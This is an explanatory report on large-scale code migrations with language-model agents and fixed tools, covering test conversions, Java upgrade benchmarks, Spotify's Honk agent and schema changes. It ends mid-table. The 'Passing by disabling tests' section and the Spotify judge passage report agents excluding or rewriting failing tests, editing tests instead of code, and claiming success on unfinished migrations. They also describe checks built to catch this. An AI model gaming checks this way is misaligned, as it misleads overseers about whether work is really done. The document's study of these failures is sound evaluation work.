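Airbnb converted nearly 3,500 test files in six weeks, using fixed programs mainly to check a language model's edits. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, Covey-Brandt describes how the model rewrote each file's Enzyme code and the system then ran the tests, a style checker and a type checker. When a check failed, the model received the errors and the latest version of the file and tried again. Most of the simple and medium files that succeeded did so within ten attempts.

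For harder files, Airbnb gave the model much more context, including the component's code, good tests from the same project and as many as 50 related files. Covey-Brandt found that choosing the right files mattered more than perfecting the wording of the instructions.

The first full run completed 75% of the files in four hours. The system wrote a comment in each file recording which checks the file had passed, so engineers could group the failures by cause. They took five or ten files with the same problem, adjusted the instructions or scripts until those files passed, and then reran all the remaining files. After four days, 97% of the files were complete. The system had tried many of the rest 50 to 100 times. Engineers finished the last 3%, just under 100 files, by hand in another week.

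The four hours and four days exclude the time spent building the system, which the six weeks include. Airbnb's 97% is the share of whole files that passed every check, so the closest Slack figure is the 16% of files fully converted, not the 80%. Airbnb allowed far more attempts and supplied more context, while Slack stopped after one retry because of the cost, according to ZenML. The models may also have differed.

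Slack and Airbnb used models that newer ones have surpassed, so the work the companies left to people is a poor guide to what today's agents would leave. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, dates Airbnb's account to March 2025, when he considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet the leading coding model.

### Asana's $12,000 migration

By 2026, Asana could convert its tests with a much simpler method. It ran up to four Codex agents at a time, each in a different directory, with a five-sentence prompt telling them to convert the tests, follow the existing style and check their work. According to Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026), this took a week and a half of engineering time over two calendar weeks and removed Enzyme completely. The models cost about $11,000 and the computing infrastructure another $1,000. More elaborate setups, such as detailed instructions or a file of running notes, mostly made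 the results worse.

Dan Ubilla, who leads Asana's developer productivity group, told Gergely that the company began with more than 4,000 Enzyme files and had converted about 25% of them before this project. Earlier work had also improved the tools for writing tests, and the agents could copy good examples from the codebase. Internal documents that still recommended Enzyme sometimes misled the agents.

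Asana compares the $12,000 with roughly $6 million for doing the work by hand, but accounts differ on what the $6 million covers. In Asana's main post, it covers a wider job that includes better test coverage and cleaning up old testing code. Asana's *We zijn in 2 weken van Enzyme overgestapt* (2026), the version on its Dutch site, bases the figure on three engineers working for five years. OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) calls it the cost of the previous staffing plan.

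Ubilla gave Gergely yet another explanation. Asana had made a generous estimate of the time needed to convert one file, multiplied it by the 3,000 or so files that remained, and added the work of removing the library. Five years was how long Asana expected to take to finish a low-priority project that people worked on when they had time. Gergely thinks the $6 million is probably too high, partly because engineers get faster after converting a few files.

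Asana's estimate for manual work is about $2,000 per file, or ten hours at the salaries it used. Slack's estimate implies about four and a half hours per file. Airbnb expected its 3,500 files to take a year and a half of engineering time, which is less than an hour per file if it meant one engineer. At Airbnb's rate, converting Asana's remaining files by hand would have cost about $500,000. Asana's $12,000 figure for the agents leaves out the engineers' time, which would roughly double it. With both adjustments, the agents still cost about a twentieth as much as manual work, but the 500-to-1 ratio implied by Asana's figures is not reliable.

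Asana also does not report how many of the agents' changes needed correcting, so there is no figure to compare with Airbnb's 97%. OpenAI states that an engineer reviewed every proposed change. If the week and a half of engineering time includes that review, there was little more than a minute available per file.

### What a passing test proves

A converted test that passes is consistent with the component's current behaviour, but it may pass because it checks less than the old test did. A test with no checks would always pass. Retrying a file up to 100 times gives a model more chances to produce a weaker test, and coding agents sometimes disable tests they cannot fix.

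*Mutation Testing as a Safety Net for Test Code Refactoring* (Parsai, Murgia and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example in which a copying mistake during refactoring changed a test to require a manager's pay to be at least 1,500 instead of 2,500. All the tests still passed and still ran every line of the program. Parsai and colleagues then used mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many the tests catch. The old tests caught one of two planted faults, and the new ones caught neither.

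Slack instructed the model to ignore capitalization when searching for text and to accept matches within longer text, which could weaken tests in a similar way. If a button's label changed from "Save" to "Unsaved", a test written this way could still find it. Even the official conversion of the `Welcome` test is slightly looser than the original, because `toHaveTextContent` accepts extra text around the greeting and `toEqual` does not.

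Airbnb reports that it kept the original intent of its tests and its overall code coverage, meaning the share of the program's code that the tests run. Code coverage can reveal that a conversion has dropped whole tests, but not that it has weakened a check, as the example of the manager's pay shows. *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models* (Alves, Montandon and Hora, 2026) evaluates two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on moving Python tests from one library to another. Of 480 attempts, 51.5% failed. Code coverage was unchanged in the rest, which again does not rule out weaker checks. All 156 attempts on one project failed, and without that project the failure rate would be 28%.

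Current agents can also lose checks when they translate tests. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, asked agents running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 to translate the tests of 50 projects from C++ to Rust. The original tests caught 55.9% of planted faults on average, and the translated ones caught between 48.9% and 51.4%. The translated tests caught fewer faults than the originals in 55% of projects and, in the worst case, nearly 70% fewer. Moving to another programming language is a bigger change than replacing Enzyme, so these rates may not apply to Asana. But the agents could write good Rust tests. When they wrote tests from the Rust program alone, those tests nearly always caught at least as many faults as the translations did.

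Raghavendra and colleagues also found weak checks in new tests. In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that handles incoming mail, and the test still passed after the researchers replaced the whole function with a line that returned zero.

Slack, Airbnb and Asana could have used mutation testing to compare their old and new tests, because Enzyme and React Testing Library can run side by side on the same components. None of them reports doing so. The results would have needed some interpretation, because React Testing Library is designed to ignore a few faults that an Enzyme test may catch, such as a fault in a stored value that never affects the page. Elastic's *enzyme to rtl* (2026), another set of instructions for agents, tells them to delete tests of elements that never appear on the page and to leave a comment explaining why.

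Engineers at the software company HubSpot moved more than 76,000 tests in two and a half years with almost no automation, because they wanted to reconsider what each test should check rather than convert the tests one-to-one. They expected AI to be faster but doubted they would be as happy with the tests it produced. HubSpot now thinks codemods and agents together could have greatly sped up the simple cases, but it is less sure about complex tests that cover several components.

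## Java version upgrades: rule-based tools against agents

Slack, Airbnb and Asana each converted different tests in a different way, so it is hard to tell from their results whether a fixed tool or an agent would do better on the same code. Java upgrades allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have run OpenRewrite and AI agents on the same open-source projects. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested both on moving 228 projects from Java 8 to Java 17. OpenRewrite succeeded on 7.0% of them and the best agent on 52.3%. However, OpenRewrite ran only once, nobody finished the work it left undone, and all 228 projects were chosen because they break on Java 17.

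### What the upgrade involves

The projects in these studies use Maven, a build tool that reads a project's settings from a file called `pom.xml`. The file gives the Java version, the plugins Maven runs during a build, and the outside libraries the project depends on. An upgrade starts with a simple edit:

```diff
- <java.version>1.8</java.version>
+ <java.version>17</java.version>
```

This edit can break the project because Java has removed some features since version 8 and now restricts access to its internals. Some libraries and plugins must also be upgraded to work on Java 17, and their new versions may break the project's code. May and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of library releases contained at least one breaking change.

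OpenRewrite's recipe for the upgrade combines smaller recipes. *Migrate to Java 17*, from Moderne, the company behind OpenRewrite, lists 27 of them. One performs the whole upgrade to Java 11, and others raise the Java version in the build settings, upgrade plugins, replace removed methods and adopt newer syntax. Some of the 27 contain further recipes, which probably explains OpenRewrite's own count of 180.

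*JMigBench* (Amin, Fei and colleagues, 2026) searched Java projects for the names of removed features, and the search for `ORB`, part of an old system for communication between programs, matched part of the word "forbidden". OpenRewrite can use type information to avoid such false matches, but only if it can first work out the project's build settings and find its libraries.

### From compiling to passing tests

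May and colleagues counted an upgrade as successful if it met three conditions:

- The project compiles on the new Java version.
- All the original tests pass without modification.
- The share of the program's lines that the tests run falls by no more than five percentage points.

The agents could read and write files, search the web and run the full build. They had up to 100 steps to fix whatever went wrong. The table shows how OpenRewrite and three of the models performed on the Java 17 upgrade.

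| Method | Compiled | Passed tests | Met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRewrite | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| OpenRewrite, counting only the 159 projects it could parse | 78.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| Agent with DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% | 10.7% |

Newer models have long since overtaken all three. Each model also had only one attempt per project, so small differences between them mean little.

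OpenRewrite got about 124 projects to compile, but only 16 of those passed their tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 182 to compile and 144 to pass. On the projects it could parse, OpenRewrite's compilation rate was close to Gemini's overall rate, so most of its disadvantage was in passing tests.

Some of this drop comes from how the conditions work. A single failing test fails the whole project, so small gaps add up, as in any migration with many steps. Maven's `compile` command also skips test code, so a test that no longer compiles counts against a project only under the second condition.

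Other problems appear only at run time. A test in native-lib-loader, a small Java library, relied on Java loading the program's classes with a `URLClassLoader`, which was true in Java 8 but not in later versions. The test looks up the method it needs by name while running, so the compiler does not detect the problem, much as it did not detect the old class name in the billing program's settings file. May and colleagues do not break down OpenRewrite's failures by cause, so it is unclear how many were of this kind.

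An agent can read the error from a failed test and try something else, whereas OpenRewrite stops after applying its rules. If a project depends on an abandoned library with no direct replacement, OpenRewrite leaves that problem for a developer. May and colleagues expected it to do worse than agents on complete upgrades because its purpose is to save developers time, not to work autonomously. The 7.0% is its coverage by projects, and they do not report its coverage by edits.

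OpenRewrite could not parse 69 of the 228 projects (30%) because of differences in how they were configured and how they obtained their libraries. May and colleagues counted these as failures, but excluding them raises the success rate only to 10.1%, so parsing problems explain little of the gap. A developer could also correct a project's configuration and run the tool again.

May and colleagues name only the recipe for Java 21, so it is uncertain which recipe produced the Java 17 results. A Java 17 compiler rejects a project set to Java 21, so they probably used another recipe or adjusted the settings for Java 17. The uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion, since OpenRewrite's success rate on the Java 21 upgrade was 7.5%.

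### A sample of hard cases

May and colleagues started with 30,000 popular Maven projects, of which 6,554 built and passed their tests on Java 8. About 4,800 of these (73%) also built on Java 17 without changes. From the 1,746 that broke, the researchers kept the 228 with a permissive licence and tests covering at least half of the code.

The choice of projects greatly affects the result. If the 228 are typical of the 1,746, and neither OpenRewrite nor the agent damages a project that already works, then about 75% of the 6,554 projects would work on Java 17 after running OpenRewrite, and about 87% after running the best agent. Nearly all of that 75% would have worked without any edits. But a company with hundreds of Java programs would probably find a much smaller gap between the two methods than 7% against 52%.

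The 228 projects may also be harder to upgrade than the other projects that broke. Well-tested projects have more tests that can fail, and May and colleagues suspect their sample contains many reusable libraries, which tend to depend on Java's internals more than ordinary applications do. Every model did worse on projects with more code, tests or dependencies.

### Upgrading the libraries as well

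In *MigrationBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested a hybrid in which a fixed program upgrades a project's libraries and an agent repairs whatever breaks. They chose 300 Maven projects that were larger and more complex than most, and measured success at two goals. A *minimal* migration makes the project build and pass its tests on Java 17. A *maximal* migration also moves its libraries to their latest major versions as of November 2024. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 80 model calls per project.

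| Method | Minimal migration | Maximal migration | Model calls per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRewrite | 16.33% | 2.00% | none |
| Plain agent | 71.67% | 15.33% | 33.68 |
| Agent told to upgrade libraries | not tested | 45.67% | 49.22 |
| Agent told to upgrade libraries, with a version look-up tool | not tested | 53.33% | 59.22 |
| Hybrid | not tested | 53.33% | 52.55 |

Minimal migration is the fairer comparison for OpenRewrite, because its Java 17 recipe upgrades only some libraries. OpenRewrite completed 49 of the 300 projects, and the plain agent completed 215. OpenRewrite's rate is higher than in FreshBrew, perhaps because Liu and colleagues did not exclude projects that already worked on Java 17. Half of their projects also had eight test cases or fewer, so fewer tests could fail.

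Some of the plain agent's projects also failed at the testing stage. When Liu and colleagues required only that the code compile, the agent's success rate on minimal migration rose from 71.67% to 97.67%.

The plain agent scored 15.33% on maximal migration when its instructions didn't mention upgrading libraries. Adding one sentence that asked for the latest versions raised its score to 45.67%. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of the task, but the added sentence recovered about half of the drop from minimal to maximal migration.

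In the hybrid, a program first changes the version numbers in `pom.xml`, using a stored list of the latest releases. The new versions often break the code, so the agent then repairs the build and the tests, with instructions not to restore the old versions. Because the program edits only version numbers, it is much simpler than OpenRewrite, and the experiment does not show what OpenRewrite and an agent could achieve together.

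Liu and colleagues report that the hybrid made 11% fewer model calls than the agent that looked up each version itself (52.55 against 59.22). The hybrid made 56% more calls than the plain agent, which had an easier task.

The fixed step does not seem to have made the upgrades more successful. The hybrid and the agent with the look-up tool each completed 23 more projects than the agent that had to remember the latest versions. Both had current information about library versions. The fixed step saved the hybrid's agent some of the work of finding and entering those versions.

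Most of the difficulty lay in the repairs. With the same fixed step, the hybrid's success rate depended on the model, at 45.33% with GLM-5, 22.33% with Qwen3-Coder-480B and 6.33% with DeepSeek-V3.1. The choice of projects also mattered. The hybrid with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72.79% of 283 projects sampled from the full collection of 5,102.

Companies already sell hybrids of this kind. *Java 8 to Java 25 with IBM Bob* (Eisele, 2026) describes an IBM product that applies OpenRewrite recipes and then has an agent inspect the code, propose further changes and run the build again. Eisele tried it on one small application, so his account illustrates the method but does not measure how well it works.

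### Results from 2026

Amazon Science's *Leaderboard* for MigrationBench, whose latest entry dates from May 2026, still ranks Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and lists none of the stronger models released since. *RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest newer comparison. It tested three agents on 122 abandoned Java projects that once worked but fail on Java 21. The agents were asked to repair the code without editing the tests or changing library versions. They sometimes edited tests anyway, so Lin and colleagues scored each result twice.

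| Method | Success with all edits kept | Success after removing edits to tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 83.6% | 62.3% |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 54.1% | 47.5% |
| OpenRewrite | not given | 2.5% |

OpenRewrite repaired three of 122 projects (2.5%), but Lin and colleagues had already removed many of the projects that fixed changes could repair. They started with 192 failing projects and applied the same build changes to each. These changes raised the Java version, upgraded plugins, reopened access to some of Java's internals, and replaced a family of old library names beginning with `javax`. This repaired 70 projects and left 122 for the comparison. OpenRewrite's upgrade recipes make several of the same kinds of changes. Fixed changes repaired 36% of the original 192 projects before the comparison, and OpenRewrite's three bring the total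 to 38%.

The agents' scores are higher than those in FreshBrew, but the projects, Java versions and rules differed, so the difference does not measure how much the models improved. GPT-5.2 is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

Major library upgrades were still difficult in late 2026. *VulnBump* (2026) reports on replacing library versions that have known security flaws, in Java and other languages. Changing the version number with a package manager was enough for 25% of major upgrades. Claude Code succeeded on 42% and a specialised agent on 81%. The specialised agent edited the application's own code in only 52% of its successful major upgrades, so a fixed tool that changed the right settings and versions might have completed some of the others. All three agents failed on 23 upgrades, most of which were to a new major version of a framework, such as Spring, that much of the project's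 code depended on.

An agent can also write a new operation for a library change that no recipe covers. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested this on 157 library updates that stopped Java projects from compiling. For example, SnakeYAML 2.0 no longer lets a program create a `Constructor` object without options. An agent wrote a program that finds every empty `Constructor()` call and adds `new LoaderOptions()`.

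Reyes and colleagues reran each such program outside the agent's session, in case the agent had fixed the project partly by editing it directly. With the best combination of model and code-editing library, the programs repaired 78.6% of the projects that the agents had worked on. When the researchers applied the programs to other projects broken by the same update, only 33.3% of attempts succeeded. The success rate was at least 80% for updates where every project used the changed feature the same way. Reuse therefore depends on uniform code, as it did with Coccinelle's rules for the Linux kernel. These repairs only had to fix compilation errors, and FreshBrew's results suggest that some of the repaired projects would still fail their tests.

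### Passing by disabling tests

An agent that must make a build pass can either fix the program or stop the failing tests from running. May and colleagues told their agents not to delete tests or comment them out, but some agents disabled tests in other ways.

In the project DaisyDiff, two tests failed on Java 17, and Gemini 2.5 Flash added a setting to `pom.xml` that excluded them from the build. In native-lib-loader, GPT-4.1 rewrote the test that depended on `URLClassLoader` so that it silently skips itself on newer versions of Java. Both builds then passed.

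In a third case, which involved no tampering, o3-mini's upgrade of a sample business application left the program unable to find the component that tracks shipments. The program caught the error and logged it, so the test passed, and the agent accepted the result without dealing with the error.

The condition on test coverage is meant to catch such cases, because coverage falls when the tests no longer reach some of the code. May and colleagues chose the limit by examining 50 upgrade attempts. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, and every drop of more than five points came from a shortcut. The limit misses many shortcuts because they caused smaller drops.

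Of roughly 144 projects that passed their tests after Gemini's upgrade, about 25 (17%) failed the coverage check. None of the 16 that passed after OpenRewrite's upgrade did. Sixteen is a small sample, but this result is also to be expected, because OpenRewrite's upgrade does not react to failing tests and so has no reason to disable them. This is an advantage for a supervisor, although OpenRewrite finishes far fewer projects.

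Liu and colleagues compared the names of the test methods before and after the upgrade, which reveals tests that an agent has deleted, renamed or marked as disabled. They also required Maven to run at least as many tests as before, which would catch the excluded tests in DaisyDiff. The rewritten test in native-lib-loader could probably pass both checks, since it keeps its name and Maven may still count it. A coverage check can catch it if the skipped code is large enough. As with the converted web tests, none of these checks would reliably detect a test that verifies less than before.

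Another approach is to discard every edit to the tests and run the originals, as Lin and colleagues did. On the Java projects, this reduced Kimi K2.5's successes from 102 to 76. In a parallel experiment on 193 Python projects, though, about 90% of the edits behind successes lost this way were plausible adaptations to newer libraries, and about 10% were direct bypasses such as skipping a test. Discarding test edits also turned six of GPT-5.2's failures on Java projects into successes, because the model had repaired the program but broken the tests.

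Preventing test edits worked better than removing them later. On the Python projects, Kimi K2.5 succeeded on 44.6% when Lin and colleagues kept all its edits, 22.8% when they removed its changes to tests afterward, and 41.5% when they blocked such changes during the run. The agent had often been able to repair the program but had changed the tests instead. Blocking test edits lowered its success rate by only about three percentage points, far less than confining it to OpenRewrite would have. Lin and colleagues did not try blocking on the Java projects.

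An agent can also pass every test by leaving the old code in use. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 larger migrations, such as rewriting a C library in Rust or replacing Maven with another build tool. In 30 of 520 runs, the project passed every test although the agent had not completed the migration. For Java upgrades, Liu and colleagues guard against this by checking the version number that the compiler writes into each compiled file, which is 61 for Java 17.

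Even a complete migration that passes unmodified tests can change what a program does. In SWE Refactor Bench, 88 runs completed the migration and passed every test, including runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Hong and colleagues then gave six other agents an hour each to look for differences from the original program, and the agents found at least one in 60 of the 88. One migrated server handled an upload differently if the request contained an extra space. The rate would probably be lower for Java upgrades, which change much less of a program. However, neither May and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues searched their upgraded projects in this way.

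## Spotify: from migration scripts to a coding agent

The Java studies ran OpenRewrite only once on each project. Spotify, the audio-streaming company, has run fixed transformation scripts across thousands of repositories (separately stored bodies of code) for years, and has a permanent team to improve the tooling. The scripts made a huge number of simple changes, but harder migrations often stalled with much of the company's code still on the old version. In 2025, Spotify began giving the harder changes to a coding agent.

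### One script, thousands of repositories

Spotify's software has thousands of components, such as backend services and data pipelines, each owned by a single team. For an upgrade, Spotify used to ask hundreds of teams to edit their own code. One Java upgrade took eight months and about 2,000 change requests, which are proposed edits that a repository's owners can accept or reject. Spotify responded with Fleet Management, in which the team that maintains a library also updates everyone else's code to work with new versions.

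A Spotify engineer first writes a program that makes the edit and lists the repositories that need it. These programs have ranged from short shell scripts to OpenRewrite recipes. A tool called Fleetshift then copies each repository, runs the program on the copy and opens a change request with the result. If the engineer allows it, another service merges the change into the main code as soon as the repository's tests pass. In 2022 Fleetshift opened more than 270,000 change requests. The service merged 77% of them without human review, and people merged another 11%.

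By June 2026 Fleet Management had merged more than 2.5 million changes, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026). Many repeat the same small edit. For example, one program updates the version of a shared list of libraries in each backend service every working day, and each update is a separate change request. The total is good evidence that scripts save a lot of routine work, but it does not measure how many migrations they could finish.

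### What the 70% measures

InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports on a talk by two Spotify engineers about the limits of the scripts. Scripts could bring 70% of the fleet to a new version in under a week, down from nearly a year. The other 30% contained so many unusual cases that migrations stayed unfinished.

The 70% figure seems to have begun as a milestone for timing updates. In 2023 Spotify reported that the time for a new version of its service framework to reach 70% of backend services had fallen from about 200 days to under seven. It could as easily have measured the time to reach 50% or 90%. For the shared list of libraries, 80% of backend services were on a version less than a week old. Data pipelines took about 30 days to reach 70%. The scripts' coverage varied with the kind of change and code, so 30% is not a general estimate of the share they left undone.

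Scripts could perhaps have made some of the missing changes. ZenML's *Fleet-Wide Autonomous Code Migrations with AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of the same talk, mentions that teams often declared success at 70%. The unfinished 30% would then include changes that nobody thought worth scripting.

Spotify's program for updating libraries in Java projects has a simple task: find each `pom.xml` file and change the version numbers in it. Special cases made the program grow to more than 20,000 lines, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later*. Few teams had the time or expertise to write such programs, so most automated changes were simple.

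Program code varies even more than build files. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Spotify's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, says that replacing one method becomes complicated when programmers can call it in five different ways. Suppose a library's new version adds a required time limit to its `load` method. These invented lines all depend on the old version:

```java
User u = users.load(id);

List<User> found = ids.stream().map(users::load).toList();

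class TestUsers extends Users {
    User load(String id) { return ADA; }
}
```

A script can easily change the first call to `users.load(id, limit)`. The second line passes the method itself and has no brackets to put the time limit in, so the script must write a small function around the call and choose a parameter name that the surrounding code does not already use. The third piece, a stand-in for tests, may still compile after the upgrade, but it no longer replaces the real `load` because the two methods now take different parameters. Scripting a rare form like this one can take as long as scripting a common one, but it finishes the upgrade in far fewer repositories.

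### A prompt in place of the script

Spotify began testing language models in Fleet Management in February 2025. Engineers now write a prompt instead of a program, and an agent called Honk edits each repository. The steps for choosing repositories and for opening, reviewing and merging change requests stayed the same. Anthropic's *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK* dates the move to Anthropic's agent software to July 2025.

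Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes an early in-house agent that received a list of files and had ten rounds of editing and build feedback, with up to three retries. It could change a setting or a single line, but when it had to change a method and all its callers across several files, it often ran out of rounds or lost track of the task. Claude Code did better, and by November 2025 Spotify had used it for about 50 migrations.

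Spotify learned from these migrations that a prompt should state when the agent must *not* act, for instance when a repository's Java version lacks a feature that the new code needs. Such an instruction is a precondition written in English, which an agent may misread or ignore, whereas a fixed tool checks its preconditions on every run. Spotify also gave the agent very few tools, because each extra tool made its behaviour harder to predict. At that stage the company still had no structured way to compare prompts and relied mostly on intuition.

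### Merged changes and time saved

Teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's changes by November 2025. The abstract of the conference talk *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Kelly-Fenton and Mitic, 2026) puts the total at over 3,000. By the time of the talk in March 2026, Spotify was merging 1,000 changes every ten days, compared with 1,000 every three months six months earlier.

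This is roughly a ninefold increase, but not all of it came from migrations. Engineers had started to call the agent from Slack, their chat program, to fix bugs and do other small jobs. Fleet Management now used both scripts and the agent, and the scripts still made far more changes. They were already merging about 7,500 a week in 2023, compared with about 700 a week for the agent in March 2026.

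Spotify claims that the agent saved 60–90% of the time on these migrations "compared to writing the code by hand". It does not explain how it measured this, or whether the figure includes the time spent writing prompts and reviewing results. The figure also doesn't show how much time the agent saved compared with a script, which also saves most of the manual work once written.

Anthropic, which supplies the model, used the top of that range as the headline of its customer page. Spotify also has a commercial interest, because it sells Fleetshift and Honk to other companies. Nearly all the figures about Honk come from these two companies, and each publicises the other's work. Tech Trenches' *Honk Is Not Magic* (2026), a critical newsletter article, objects that Spotify has not defined measures such as the share of AI-assisted contributions. It also points out that there are no figures on defects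 or on changes that Spotify later undid. Without those figures, the number of merged changes is weak evidence of how many were correct.

A recent Java migration across Spotify's backend services took three days. An earlier upgrade took eight months, but it happened before Fleet Management existed, so scripts, better tests and automatic merging probably account for part of the improvement. Spotify does not report what share of the services had migrated by the end of the third day.

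### Moving the checks and dropping the judge

Spotify worried most about changes that passed every test but were wrong, because reviewers could easily miss one among thousands. *Background Coding Agents*, the third post in Spotify's series on the agent, describes two kinds of check. The first is a verification tool that chooses suitable builds and tests for each repository and returns the most relevant errors. It runs again when the agent finishes, and a failure prevents the change request from opening.

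These checks originally ran in the agent's own environment, which lacked some of the credentials the tests needed and could not build iPhone apps. Spotify moved them to the build system it already used for its engineers' code. The agent now uploads its edits to a separate branch, the build system tests them, and only edits that pass become a change request. This way, an agent can work in a restricted sandbox while its code is tested under realistic conditions.

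The second kind of check was a model, or "judge", that compared the agent's edits with the original prompt. It rejected about a quarter of the agent's sessions, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions, for example by disabling unreliable tests, a shortcut also seen in the Java studies. The agent corrected itself after about half of the rejections.

Gustavsson recalls that the judge raised the success rate of change requests from 20–30% to 80%. The published rejection rates cannot explain that improvement. Suppose 30 of 100 sessions would have produced a good change. If the judge rejected 25 bad changes, and the agent repaired half of them and discarded the rest, 42.5 of the remaining 87.5 changes would be good, or 49%. Gustavsson may be remembering an earlier version of the agent, when the judge had more mistakes to catch.

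Spotify later removed the judge. InfoQ reports that the judge had blocked valid changes, and that newer models needed only verification steps in the prompt. Spotify has not published a comparison of the agent's results with and without the judge. It now relies mainly on the agent itself and human reviewers to find unrequested edits that pass the tests.

### Two datasets and 1,800 pipelines

The agent still left some work to people in a migration of data pipelines. At the end of 2025, Spotify needed to retire two heavily used datasets about its users. About 1,800 pipelines read from them directly, and the company had six months to move those pipelines to new versions of the datasets. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, the April 2026 post in the series, describes how one team used Honk for the migration.

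The pipelines used three frameworks. Two, BigQuery Runner and dbt, are based on the database language SQL, and teams across Spotify used them similarly. The third, Scio, is based on the programming language Scala, and its pipelines varied greatly from team to team. The agent could not look up documentation or dataset layouts at the time, so the prompt had to describe every variation it might encounter. This became unmanageable for Scio, and the team stopped trying to automate those migrations.

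For the SQL pipelines, the team first asked Claude to turn the migration guide for human engineers into instructions for the agent. The guide left gaps, and the agent often guessed wrongly which new field should replace an old one. Results improved once the team listed the replacements in tables. With those tables, a fixed tool that understands SQL could probably have made many of these edits, but Spotify does not mention trying one.

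Some fields had no single correct replacement. Suppose the old dataset has a field called `country`, and the new one separates the country where a user signed up from the country where the user is now. A report on advertising and a report on sign-ups might need different fields, and the query alone may not reveal which. The team told the agent to leave such fields as they were and add a comment above each one with a link to the guide, along these lines:

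```sql
-- Choose signup_country or current_country (see migration guide)
country,
```

This is the leave-and-mark fallback, which leaves the decision to the person who knows what the report is for. It works only for fields the team has already identified as ambiguous, because an agent that meets an ambiguous field not on the list may guess, as it did with the first set of instructions.

Uniform code made edits to the SQL pipelines easier to automate. But the pipelines rarely had tests that could run during a build, so the agent could not check its own work. The teams that owned the pipelines had to test the changes by hand before merging them.

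Spotify completed 240 automated change requests this way. One request can update several pipelines in the same repository, and Spotify does not report how many of the 1,800 pipelines the 240 requests covered.

The estimate of time saved has a similar problem. Spotify estimated that the whole migration would take one engineer about ten weeks by hand, or roughly 13 minutes per pipeline, and reports the same ten weeks as the time saved. If the estimate covered all 1,800 pipelines, the real saving must have been smaller, because people still had to deal with the Scio pipelines, the marked fields and the testing. Writing the agent's instructions also took time.

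### Making the code more uniform

Spotify also responds to the remainder by reducing the variety that creates it. Every unfinished migration leaves an old and a new way of doing the same thing. After three unfinished migrations, the next one could have to handle up to eight combinations of old and new code. Using an agent does not remove this problem, because its prompt then needs conditions for the different cases. ZenML gives the example of separate instructions for Java 11 and Java 17, which become unnecessary once every component has moved to Java 25.

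Boards of senior engineers now choose the recommended technologies for each kind of component. Honk helps finish old migrations, and automatic checks flag code that departs from the standards. Google similarly redesigned its settings files so that one line could turn on Arm releases, but Spotify is applying the idea to its whole codebase.

Spotify reports, without giving numbers, that agents do measurably worse in its more fragmented code. Uniform code should help scripts at least as much. If every team called `load` in the same way, the script for the new time limit could be a single rule. An agent that leaves the code more uniform after a messy migration could therefore make the next one simple enough for a fixed tool.

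Standardisation was already a goal in 2023, when Spotify had doubled in a year the share of components that fully used its standard technologies. It takes long-term investment and the authority to tell teams which technologies to use. It also restricts teams, which need some freedom to try new technologies. Gustavsson makes this point in a talk transcribed in Sozai's *Coding is no longer the constraint*, saying that Spotify wants to keep some variety but choose it deliberately.

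### More changes than people can review

By March 2026, Spotify's engineers saw reviewing code, rather than writing it, as the bottleneck. Most changes made by scripts had avoided review by merging automatically, but that is riskier for an agent's free-form edits. Developers were also using AI for everyday work, and by June they had 76% more change requests to review. In the same talk, Gustavsson says the number of reviews is one of developers' most frequent complaints.

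Spotify has started closing old change requests and lets some engineers who run migrations approve the resulting changes themselves. Self-approval saves time, and those engineers know the migration best, but it removes an independent check on edits that vary between repositories. Spotify also merges some changes without human review when it considers them safe enough. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the rise in merged changes led Spotify to review its quality controls.

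Automatic merging has risks even for routine updates. Singer, in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, describes an automated library upgrade in 2026 that passed every check, then failed in production and affected users. Singer does not say whether a script or an agent made the edit. Either could have caused the failure, because changing a version number is a simple text edit, but the new version may behave differently in ways the tests do not cover. Spotify is adding safeguards and more rollback capacity, and will schedule automated changes for the owning team's working hours. It had described the same rule in 2023, so by 2026 the rule either had lapsed or did not apply to every automated change.

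## Database schema changes and data moves

Spotify's agent edited queries that read stored data but did not change the data itself, so an engineer could restore any query it got wrong. Changing stored data is riskier because a wrong value may overwrite the only copy of the right one. Fixed tools can reliably rearrange a database, but they often cannot determine what the new values should be.

A relational database keeps its data in tables, with a row for each record and a column for each kind of fact. The schema is the structure of those tables, including the column names and the type of value each column holds. SQL has commands for changing both the schema and the data.

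### Dividing a name

Suppose a shop's `customer` table holds each customer's name in one column, `full_name`, and the shop wants separate columns for given name and family name. The change to the schema takes two standard commands:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customer ADD COLUMN given_name text;
ALTER TABLE customer ADD COLUMN family_name text;
```

The database creates both columns and leaves them empty. Someone must now decide how each name divides. A simple rule would treat the last word as the family name:

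| Stored name | Result of the rule (given / family) | Correct division (given / family) |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | Ada / Lovelace | Ada / Lovelace |
| Mary Ann Evans | Mary Ann / Evans | Mary Ann / Evans |
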